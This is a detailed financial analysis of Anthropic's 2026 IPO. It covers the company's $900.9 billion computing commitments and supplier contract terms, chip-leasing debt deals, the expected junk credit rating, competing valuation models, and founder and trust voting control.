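Anthropic gave investors no forecast for the fourth quarter, only the October run rate and a warning that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply. If the run rate stays at $81 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $20 billion, up 19% from the third. If it keeps rising 14% a month, revenue will be about $23 billion, up 37%. Both growth rates are below the third quarter's 47%, which disappointed investors.

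## The $900 billion of computing commitments and the expected junk rating

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts to pay its suppliers $900.9 billion through 2045, mostly for computing. That is about 25 times its revenue in the twelve months to September. Most of the total is future payments for chips, electricity and buildings rather than debt in the ordinary sense, and some of the data centers do not exist yet. But Anthropic must pay much of it even if customers stop buying Claude, which is a large part of why lenders expect the company to receive a junk credit rating.

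### How the total grew

The first public figure was $518 billion, from a confidential draft that leaked in September. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026), a Reuters report carried by KSL, listed six suppliers whose contracts add up to almost exactly that sum. The public filing of 26 October left the total blank, so readers added up the commitments themselves. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a much lower figure than Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion. Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

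The known increases among the six suppliers in the draft total about $60 billion, made up of $36.0 billion for SpaceX, $13.5 billion for Microsoft and $10.2 billion for Google. Much of the rest of the $383 billion increase must come from suppliers and leases that the $518 billion left out, so it was not all new contracts signed in those six weeks.

The $900.9 billion also excludes payments under agreements that do not fix a price. Anthropic expects these to add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this is for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031. With these payments, the total is more than $1 trillion.

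### Who gets the money

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
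| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft breaks the contract or does not deliver |
| Lambda | At least $34.9 billion | | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot lease a site |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | | Depends on price, financing and capacity |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | | |

The Broadcom and AMD amounts are from the September draft and may have changed since. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google's and Amazon's contracts contain a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe Google $21.3 billion.

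The eight contracts come to about $624 billion if the whole SpaceX contract counts. That leaves more than $275 billion for other suppliers, any growth in the Broadcom leases, and data centers. Anthropic is moving from renting everything through cloud companies toward leasing chips and buildings itself. TeraWulf, for example, has leased it about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky for twenty years, starting in 2027 and 2028. Leases like this presumably explain why the payments run to 2045, even though the three big cloud contracts end by 2036.

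### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers in about six months. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The maximum had risen to $84.5 billion by the September draft and to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December. That is more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, which Sean puts at roughly $34 billion.

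It is also the easiest of the large contracts to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of both agreements by the end of May, having paid at most about $19 billion from December onward. Most of the $120.5 billion is therefore an estimate of what Anthropic will spend if neither company ends the agreements early.

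SpaceX can leave the agreement just as easily. Elon Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own AI models. Those models compete with Anthropic's, so SpaceX might one day prefer to keep the chips for itself.

Losing this capacity in 2027 would hurt Anthropic, because much of what could replace it will come later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) assume in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because it plans to replace expensive short-term capacity of this kind. They also noticed that Anthropic's short-term computing bill for the third quarter ($5.0 billion) nearly matched SpaceX's revenue from an unnamed "Customer B" ($5.03 billion). Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic, though neither company's filings confirm it.

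### What Anthropic can cancel

Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion, or 24%, was for contracts that someone had the right to end or that depended on conditions not yet met, such as the supplier borrowing money, finding a site or getting a permit. Nscale, for example, has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money for its data centers.

These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for capacity that never arrives, but they are less useful if the capacity arrives and Anthropic no longer needs it. A fall in demand for Claude would not by itself release Anthropic from its contract with Lambda if Lambda had found its site. Apart from the later years of the SpaceX contract, Anthropic could probably escape well under $213.8 billion of its commitments because of weak sales.

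The conditions also make the supply less certain. Smaller cloud companies borrow to buy chips and use contracts with customers such as Anthropic to persuade lenders. In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death" among the smaller ones. Musk sells competing capacity and has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's amended prospectus also warns that capacity may be late, more expensive or never delivered if suppliers cannot get financing.

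Another part of the total is for leases that have not begun. Under American accounting rules, a lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until the tenant can start using the building or equipment, when it goes on the balance sheet. The filing's table of longer-term obligations shows $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, but it excludes leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September. The bills for the late 2020s will therefore be much larger than either the table or the balance sheet shows.

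### When the bills arrive

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The table uses the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the averages assume even payments within each period. Half the money is due by the end of 2030. The average after that is low because contracts end, and Anthropic will presumably sign new ones if it is still growing.

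The first year's commitments of $70.7 billion look manageable. They are less than Anthropic's October revenue run rate of $81 billion, and its cash and unused credit in September would have covered them twice. The IPO and the private sale have since raised its cash and investments to roughly $249 billion, if nothing else has changed. That would cover the commitments until about spring 2029, even if Anthropic spent none of its revenue on computing.

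The payments become harder to cover from October 2027. At the third quarter's ratio of computing costs to revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, two and a half times its October 2026 run rate, to support annual payments of $117 billion. To average that much over the whole period, its revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year. Revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but few companies of this size have sustained such growth for years.

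The Financial Times applied a much stricter test, calculating that Anthropic would need $602 billion of revenue to earn a 20% after-tax return on the commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). That is a return of about $180 billion a year on $900.9 billion. The calculation treats the whole sum as capital invested at the start, but Anthropic will pay half of it after 2030, and much of it is rent. It is therefore a better guide to the plan's ambition than to the revenue Anthropic needs to pay its bills.

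Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects a roughly nine-in-ten chance of growing faster. The capacity shortage in the third quarter suggests that its earlier orders were cautious, but it is less clear that the much larger orders of 2026 are.

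Advance orders have worked well so far because revenue grew faster than the bills, as Zinner noted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). But fixed bills take a larger share of revenue when sales fall. If revenue dropped by 20% and computing costs stayed the same, those costs would rise from the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue to 72 or 73 cents.

### Where the money will come from

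Anthropic intends to pay for the computing from revenue and from money it raises. The stock sales raised the largest sum, which it does not have to repay. It can also borrow $14.8 billion from an unused credit line. Banks often charge more interest on such a line when the borrower's rating is lower. If Anthropic's credit line works this way, an extra half a percentage point on the full amount would cost $74 million a year, which is small for a company of its size.

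Amazon's remaining convertible notes count as debt, but Anthropic will probably never have to repay them in cash. They convert into stock at such low prices that Amazon would be better off asking for its money back only if the stock fell more than 90%. Google's remaining $10 billion of promised funding could help with the bills, but it covers less than a tenth of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

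The $42 billion of notes that Broadcom will accept as chip rent are more like an ordinary but expensive loan. Rijo found that the 9% interest is added to the amount owed every quarter, and that the rate is 13% on notes issued during a "breach period" under the agreement. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would have grown to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The notes would help Anthropic most if it ran short of cash, but using them then would add expensive debt.

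### How a chip-leasing deal works

Anthropic can also have another company borrow the money. In the first large deal of this kind, completed in the summer of 2026, a new company with no other business borrowed about $35 billion to buy custom AI chips that Google and Broadcom developed, which it rents to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone found investors for the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reported that the chips were to go into data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

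Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. Senior lenders provided about $30.6 billion at 5.75% interest, and Broadcom promised to support their part of the debt. Junior lenders provided about $4.4 billion at a yield of around 8.5% and depend on Anthropic alone. These figures are from 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Cape Fear Advisors put the part that Broadcom guaranteed at $29 billion. At the reported rates, first-year interest is about $2.1 billion.

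If Anthropic stopped paying rent soon after the deal began and the leasing company could sell the chips for only $20 billion, the senior lenders would take all of it. Broadcom would have to cover the $10.6 billion they were still owed, if its support applied to the full shortfall. The junior lenders, who charge more because they lose money first, would lose their $4.4 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion instead, the senior lenders would be repaid in full, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the junior lenders would share the remaining $1.4 billion.

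Broadcom takes on this risk to sell more chips. Anthropic gets to use equipment worth tens of billions of dollars without borrowing in its own name, and the senior debt costs less because lenders are relying mainly on Broadcom. If the senior lenders had also charged 8.5%, the interest would have been about $840 million a year higher. Broadcom's backing probably saves less than that, because senior lenders would charge less than junior ones even without it.

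A second deal, called North Star, is larger. In October, banks were planning to raise $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Junior debt was therefore 30% of the planned $60 billion, compared with about 13% in the first deal. By the end of the month, the reported total was $63 billion. Each additional percentage point of interest on the $18 billion of junior debt would cost $180 million a year, which Anthropic would ultimately pay through its rent. Anthropic's credit rating therefore matters more to this deal than it did to the first.

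### What a junk rating would change

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch, two of the three largest agencies, define investment grade as BBB- and above. Anything from BB+ down is speculative grade, or junk. Companies in the BB range, the top of the junk category, usually pay their debts. Moody's, the third, uses a similar scale with different letters.

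BB+, the highest junk rating, is only one step below BBB-, but many insurers and pension funds have rules against holding much junk debt. A company with a junk rating therefore has fewer possible lenders and usually pays higher interest. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion and the lower rating added one percentage point to its interest rate, it would pay an extra $1 billion a year, about 1.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. It could afford that, but finding enough lenders for plans of this size could be harder.

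The rating could also affect suppliers that borrow against their contracts with Anthropic. A bank that lends to a small cloud company because Anthropic has promised to rent the company's chips will want to know how likely Anthropic is to keep that promise. If the rating made such loans more expensive or unavailable, suppliers might never build some of the capacity in the conditional contracts.

### What the agencies and lenders have said

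KBRA, a smaller agency, gave Anthropic a BB+ rating in June, before the first leasing deal closed. The rating became public in October, when the Financial Times obtained the documents. KBRA had figures for Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income, and the company's forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow or the detailed terms of the Broadcom notes. Its analysts had to make assumptions, and they used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating also came before Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November, so it is weak evidence of what the larger agencies would decide with the full accounts.

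*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers for the two companies had been pressing those agencies to give both investment-grade ratings soon after their listings. Blackstone told its investment partners for months that it expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. 凤凰网's *“黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026) reported that in late October, after the large agencies had given some guidance, Blackstone said a rating in the BB range or above was more likely. Blackstone was the anchor investor in North Star and was helping to resell its debt, so it had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's risk, which makes its lowered forecast more convincing.

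That report came out on Friday 30 October. Shares had already fallen sharply that day after results from Amazon and Intel, and the Nasdaq-100 ended the day down 3.5%. Kevin Paffrath, a YouTube market commentator, blamed the report for making the sell-off worse, and it may have contributed.

The listing did not change lenders' expectations much. On 23 November, *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Wall Street still expected a junk rating. Fund managers thought it would be in the BB range (Radar Digital, *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts*, 2026). Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not formally rated Anthropic by 1 November, and reports three weeks later still described a rating as a future event.

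SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three agencies, according to Paffrath, who thinks its rocket launches and Starlink satellite internet service explain why Anthropic is expected to be rated lower. SpaceX had less revenue than Anthropic in the third quarter, $14.6 billion compared with $17.0 billion, but it is much older and has other businesses to fall back on if demand for AI weakens. If Bloomberg is right about Customer B, though, SpaceX's credit depends more on Anthropic's than the ratings suggest, because Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter under contracts that either company will soon be able to end.

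### Does Anthropic deserve a higher rating?

Anthropic has more cash than most investment-grade companies and very little ordinary debt. 华尔街见闻 reported that it had none on its own balance sheet at the end of June, apparently leaving out the convertible notes. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. At the closing price on 3 December, it could raise another $50 billion by selling new shares equal to about 3% of the company.

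The case for a low rating is about what happens after that. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers while its customers are free to leave. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September, less than 2% of what it has promised to pay. The company is five years old and had its first quarterly operating profit of 2026 in the spring, so agencies have no record of how it copes with a bad year. Agencies also usually treat leases much like debt, so the chip deals count against Anthropic even though another company borrowed the money.

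Computing is a running cost, so Anthropic would pay for most of its $800 billion of commitments out of revenue before calculating its profit. A popular calculation by Paffrath overstates the burden by treating the commitments as something to be paid from profit. Paffrath subtracted $231 billion of cash from the $800 billion, assumed a yearly profit of $32 billion, and concluded that Anthropic would need about 17 years of profit to pay the rest. He nevertheless remained optimistic about the company and regarded the fall in share prices as a chance to buy.

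A rating just below investment grade seems reasonable on this evidence. Anthropic is very unlikely to miss a payment in the next two years, because it already has the cash. But lenders to a chip-leasing company or a data center may have to wait much longer to be repaid, and their repayment depends on Anthropic more than doubling its revenue. Anthropic also can't count on selling new shares if demand for Claude collapses, which is when it would most need the money, because its share price would fall too.

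## Is Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion? The argument over an AI bubble

At the offer price of $83, counting every share it might have to issue, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It made an operating loss that quarter, so the argument over the price is mostly about future profits. The argument continued after the IPO. At the closing price on 3 December, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on the same share count, more than the $2 trillion that skeptics had called unrealistic in October.

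### What would make the price a bubble

People often call a price a bubble if it has risen a lot or if they expect it to fall. Under a stricter definition, which is easier to test, a price is a bubble if no plausible future earnings would justify it. Analysts test this by working out what a company would have to earn to justify its price, then judging whether it could.

A stock can fall a long way without having been a bubble. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of being worth $3 trillion and a 60% chance of being worth $500 billion. The probability-weighted average is $1.5 trillion, so that is a fair price, even though buyers will probably lose two-thirds of their money.

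Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, told CNN in November that the industry's spending on AI infrastructure is "already a bubble". *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some estimates put this spending as high as $800 billion a year. If Gensler is right and companies have built too many data centers, Anthropic will pay less for new computing capacity but will still owe the prices in its existing contracts.

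### Twenty-two times sales

A valuation of $1.5 trillion is 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion (four times the quarter's $17.0 billion). The multiple is between 18 and 19 using the October run rate of $81 billion, and 42 using revenue for the twelve months to September. In August, Dina calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 43 times the run rate Anthropic had last disclosed. The multiple at the IPO was about half that, partly because the price was lower and partly because revenue had grown.

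Alphabet, Google's parent, traded at 8.4 times revenue on 26 October and Meta at 6.7 times, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia's multiple is closer to Anthropic's. In August, Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's value at more than $5 trillion, at least 23 times its revenue for the last fiscal year. But Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of that revenue as profit, so investors were paying about 42 times actual earnings.

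Cape Fear Advisors also compared Anthropic with other technology companies when they went public. The firm valued each company's annualized revenue at Alphabet's and Meta's current multiples and treated the rest of its IPO valuation as payment for future growth. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion would be worth about $567 billion at Alphabet's multiple, leaving 62% of the $1.5 trillion to come from growth. The multiples in the last column are calculated from the firm's percentages.

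| Listing | Part of the price that depended on growth | Price as a multiple of annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2004 | At most 19% | About 8 |
| Tesla, 2010 | 56% to 64% | About 19 |
| Facebook, 2012 | 56% to 65% | About 19 |
| Anthropic, 2026, at $1.5 trillion | 62% to 69% | About 22 |
| SpaceX, 2026 | 91% to 92% | About 90 |

Anthropic's multiple was therefore only a little higher than Facebook's or Tesla's, and both of those companies grew enough to justify their prices. But the comparison includes them because they later became worth more than $1 trillion, and it leaves out companies that listed at similar multiples and then failed. Anthropic's buyers also paid about $1 trillion for growth that had not happened yet, compared with about $50 billion for Facebook's.

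### How much revenue the price requires

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings worked backwards from a $2 trillion valuation. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, state their assumptions, so the same steps can be applied to $1.5 trillion:

1. An investor who wants to earn 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2.42 trillion in five years.
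2. Large American technology companies trade at 21.3 times their expected profits. At that multiple, Anthropic would need a profit of $113 billion.
3. If Anthropic has an operating margin of 30% and pays 21% of that profit in tax, it keeps 23.7 cents of each dollar of revenue. It would then need revenue of $479 billion in 2031.

That is seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue, or growth of about 48% a year for five years, and more than Google's current revenue.

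The result is sensitive to the margin. Bernstein and Cummings chose 30%, which is generous, since the median for large technology companies is 23.9%. Anthropic would need about $600 billion of revenue at the median margin, or about $360 billion at a margin of 40%. It would need about $700 billion at a 30% margin and the price on 3 December.

Bernstein and Cummings wrote that the $2 trillion valuation requires $519 billion, but their stated assumptions give about $638 billion. The same assumptions without the tax give $504 billion, so they may have left the tax out of their calculation. If so, the valuation is harder to justify than they said.

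In June, before the accounts were public, the data firm PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) concluded that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50% to justify the $965 billion valuation from its last private round. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, and PitchBook counted all of Anthropic's computing as that cost. Scaling the revenue requirement in proportion to a $1.5 trillion valuation gives about $540 billion to $700 billion.

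Two days after the October filing, Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for publishing company valuations, gave a more favorable estimate of $1.48 trillion, almost exactly Anthropic's value at the offer price. 智通财经's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on the valuation, gives his assumptions as revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74% a year. He compared using the prospectus to value Anthropic with using a kindergartner's report card to decide how much to save for college, and thought 2036 revenue could be anywhere from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

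Another analyst, Chan Ahn, calculated that Anthropic would need $725 billion of revenue by 2036 to justify a $2 trillion valuation if investors want a 10% annual return, and $950 billion if they want 13%, according to Webull, a brokerage. The table scales these results to a $1.5 trillion valuation, using Ahn's 10% case.

| Model | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
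| PitchBook | $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030 | 68% to 79% |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $479 billion in 2031 | 48% |
| Damodaran | About $1 trillion in 2036 | 31% |
| Ahn | About $544 billion in 2036 | 23% |

The main difference between the models is how long Anthropic keeps growing quickly. PitchBook assumed that growth would drop to 3% a year after 2030 and that investors would want a 12% annual return, which makes the company worth about 11 times its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) at that point. Almost all the growth therefore has to happen in the four years to 2030. Ahn allowed ten years of growth and then valued the company at 25 times its free cash flow, which makes sense only if investors in 2036 still expect it to grow quickly.

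### The most pessimistic model

New Constructs, a stock research firm, called Anthropic the most ridiculous IPO of 2026 and valued it at as little as $144 billion. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reported the firm's calculation that, to justify a $2 trillion price, Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle.

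That figure is so large because New Constructs assumed that Anthropic would keep only 10% of its revenue after tax. With the margin that Bernstein and Cummings used, $1.5 trillion of revenue would produce the same profit. The test also required revenue to grow 1,000% in 2026, which Anthropic is about to achieve. If the October run rate holds through December, revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, up from $4.6 billion.

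New Constructs' $144 billion valuation is hard to accept because Anthropic had roughly $249 billion of cash and investments after the listing, so the business itself would be worth less than nothing. Yet in the same scenario, New Constructs expects Anthropic to make $89 billion after tax in 2035. The firm's middle case is more useful. It assumes revenue grows 36% a year from 2028 and gives a value of $1.1 trillion, about a quarter below the IPO valuation.

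### Can anyone forecast this?

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks these valuation models prove little. Phalippou (2026) argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and doubts that anyone producing a trillion-dollar valuation knows what the AI industry will look like in five years.

Forecasts for 2026 support him. In January the investment firm Coatue told prospective investors that Anthropic would have revenue of $18 billion in 2026 and be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030, according to *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026). Although Coatue was making the optimistic case, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about three times its estimate. Anthropic also passed Coatue's 2030 valuation four years early, if every potential share is counted.

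Phalippou's objection is strongest against precise estimates. The models can still show whether a price depends on something unprecedented or merely rare. To justify the $83 offer price, Anthropic needed several more years of exceptional growth and the margins of a good technology company. Damodaran's estimate provides a reasoned case for that price, so it was not a bubble by the strict definition, but it left buyers with little protection if growth disappointed. The 3 December price was almost 50% above Damodaran's estimate and is much harder to defend with his central assumptions.

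### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". He cited uncertainty about the size of the market and about moats, the lasting advantages that protect a company from competitors. New Constructs argued that free, open models make it hard for companies such as Anthropic to charge enough to earn a profit.

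Some customers have already cut back. In the spring, companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a trend called "tokenmaxxing". Firms including Uber and Microsoft then found the cost unsustainable and set caps, according to R&D World. Landymore reports that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, and that many customers now do part of their work with cheaper Chinese models.

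Anthropic estimates that price cuts cost it less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. Optimists expect lower prices to increase usage by making it affordable to automate more work. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (May 2026) argues that Anthropic's market is the work that lawyers and analysts now do, which is far larger than the $1 trillion software market.

Anthropic makes the same argument in its prospectus, where it values knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. The $479 billion in revenue Anthropic would need in 2031 is only 1.2% of that. But the $40 trillion is what employers pay in wages, not money budgeted for AI. If several companies sell AI that can do an analyst's job, competition will push the price toward the cost of running the models, and employers will keep most of the savings. Fortune (2026) explained in August that an earlier figure of $30 trillion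 also measured the total market and was not a sales forecast.

### How long a lead lasts

Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Customers will evidently pay for the newest models, but Anthropic has to keep producing them. If one generation disappoints, the company could lose most of its revenue within months.

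PitchBook estimated that a lead on performance tests loses half its value in six to twelve months. It still rated Anthropic's competitive position highly, because companies build Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it takes work. Damodaran was more cautious in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), writing that customers' loyalty has not been fully tested and that companies may cut AI spending in a bad economy.

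The optimists' most ambitious reply is that AI will speed up its own development. According to PitchBook, Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude, and its engineers produce eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. If better models help Anthropic build the next ones faster, its lead could grow instead of fading. But OpenAI and Google can use their own models in the same way, and faster progress at every company would benefit customers but might not raise Anthropic's margins. The argument justifies a higher price only if Anthropic gains more from faster development than its rivals do.

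### Fixed costs and slow progress

The skeptics' other main worry is Anthropic's computing commitments, which the company must pay for even if sales fall. Optimists point out that fixed costs also make growth more profitable. Computing costs fell from more than 250% of revenue to 48% over the quarters that Damodaran examined. Optimists add that, after the third-quarter shortage, customers are already waiting for some of the new capacity.

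PitchBook had said the third quarter would be the real test of margins, because Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full price for computing in July. Computing costs rose to 58% of revenue that quarter, which by PitchBook's method leaves a gross margin of 42%. That is within the range for its middle case, in which Anthropic is worth $550 billion to $875 billion. Anthropic reaches $1.5 trillion only in the optimistic case, which requires a gross margin of at least 55% and $400 billion to $500 billion of revenue in 2030. The margin may recover as Anthropic replaces its expensive short-term capacity.

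The billionaire investor Ken Fisher told Krudy in *Investors Should Beware Anthropic's IPO* that he believes AI will transform the economy, but more slowly than its supporters think. A delay would hurt shareholders because Anthropic would need more revenue to give them the same annual return. If it reaches its 2031 target two years late, it will need $579 billion of revenue by 2033, instead of $479 billion, for an investor to earn 10% a year.

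Fisher also thinks comparisons with the dot-com crash go too far. Many companies that failed after 2000 had hardly any revenue and depended on selling more shares. He described 2026's large new listings as real businesses that may be overvalued but will not "go poof and disappear".

### Are new listings usually bad investments?

Fisher advised waiting, because companies sell shares when it suits them and buyers "almost always get a better deal" much later. The record of large IPOs mostly supports him. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 traded below their offer price a year later.

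*Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) measures returns from the first day's closing price because ordinary investors usually cannot buy at the offer price. Six months after their first day of trading, Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were all below that day's close, and only the chip designer Arm was above it. Someone who put $10,000 into each of the six would have ended up with about $10,000 less than if they had bought an index fund. On the day Anthropic listed, SpaceX was 14% below its own first-day close.

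These samples are small and they overlap, and six months or a year is a short time to judge a company. Facebook was in the losing group at six months, yet *Anthropic Is Going Public Into a Shaky Market* (Thoelcke, 2026) lists it with Visa among the large IPOs that rewarded patient owners. The record is a good reason not to rush to buy in the first days, but it is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's value in 2031.

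Whether this advice would have worked for Anthropic's shares depends on the date. Their price was lower three trading days after the first close, but much higher by 3 December.

More shares on the market could also push prices down even if the companies' prospects don't change, because investors have limited money for AI stocks. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) raised this possibility in October. Up to 797.6 million SpaceX shares were due to come out of lock-up on 8 December, and OpenAI may list in 2027.

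### What buyers and sellers revealed

*Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) called the first-day jump in the share price a strong vote of confidence for AI optimists. The heavy orders show that investors thought $83 was a good price to buy at, but not necessarily that they thought Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. Someone who expected to sell at $97 the next day had reason to order shares regardless of what the company was worth.

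Other buyers may have bought the stock as insurance. Advisor Perspectives' *The Anthropic IPO Is Spreading a Case of FOMO. Ignore It* (2026) describes people who fear that AI will destroy companies and jobs, and who want to own one of the few companies that survive. A lawyer who worries about being replaced by Claude might sensibly pay a little too much for a stock that would rise if that happened. Many such buyers could keep the price above what any reasonable profit forecast would justify.

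The fall in AI share prices is equally weak evidence for the skeptics' case. An index of chip makers had dropped 34% from its June high by the time of the IPO, and Fisher took this as a sign that enthusiasm had peaked. But rising interest rates and the prospect of export controls also lowered prices, and either can reduce the share price of a good business.

Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $700 billion between the closes on 24 November and 3 December, although the company published no new accounts in those nine days. At least one of the two prices was a poor estimate of what the company was worth, which is a reason not to read much into a move in either direction.

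### Results to watch in 2027

Revenue in 2027 will be the most useful evidence. Cape Fear Advisors projected about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues and $193 billion at the slowest of the eight growth rates it measured from the filing. It then assumed that Anthropic would grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. A buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year on the higher projection and 2.2% to 4.5% on the lower one, which is less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds.

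The lower figure is almost the same as the October run rate, so revenue would be that low only if growth stopped almost immediately. The higher one requires growth of 35% to 40% every quarter. Steady growth of 48% a year would justify the offer price and implies revenue of about $95 billion in 2027. But growth rates normally fall as companies get larger, so growth in the early years would need to be above 48%. Revenue well above $100 billion in 2027 would support the optimists.

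Anthropic's computing costs will determine whether it can turn that revenue into profit. If they fall below 45 cents per dollar of revenue, the company will have the margin in PitchBook's optimistic case. If they are above 65 cents, it would be in the pessimistic case, which valued it at no more than $290 billion.

If a rival cuts prices sharply but Anthropic's customers stay and its revenue keeps growing, the skeptics' argument about cheap models will look much weaker. Longer contracts would also help Anthropic's case, because its customers have committed to little future spending.

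## Who controls Anthropic: founders, trust and shareholders

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 got a claim on its future profits but almost no say in its decisions. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A group of independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses four of the seven directors.

The founders had no special votes while the company was private. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give them extra votes, partly to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Without it, other shareholders could easily have outvoted them, because years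 of fundraising had left the founders with a small part of the company. Each founder owned about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is about 1.8% of the shares outstanding after the offering, or about an eighth for all seven together.

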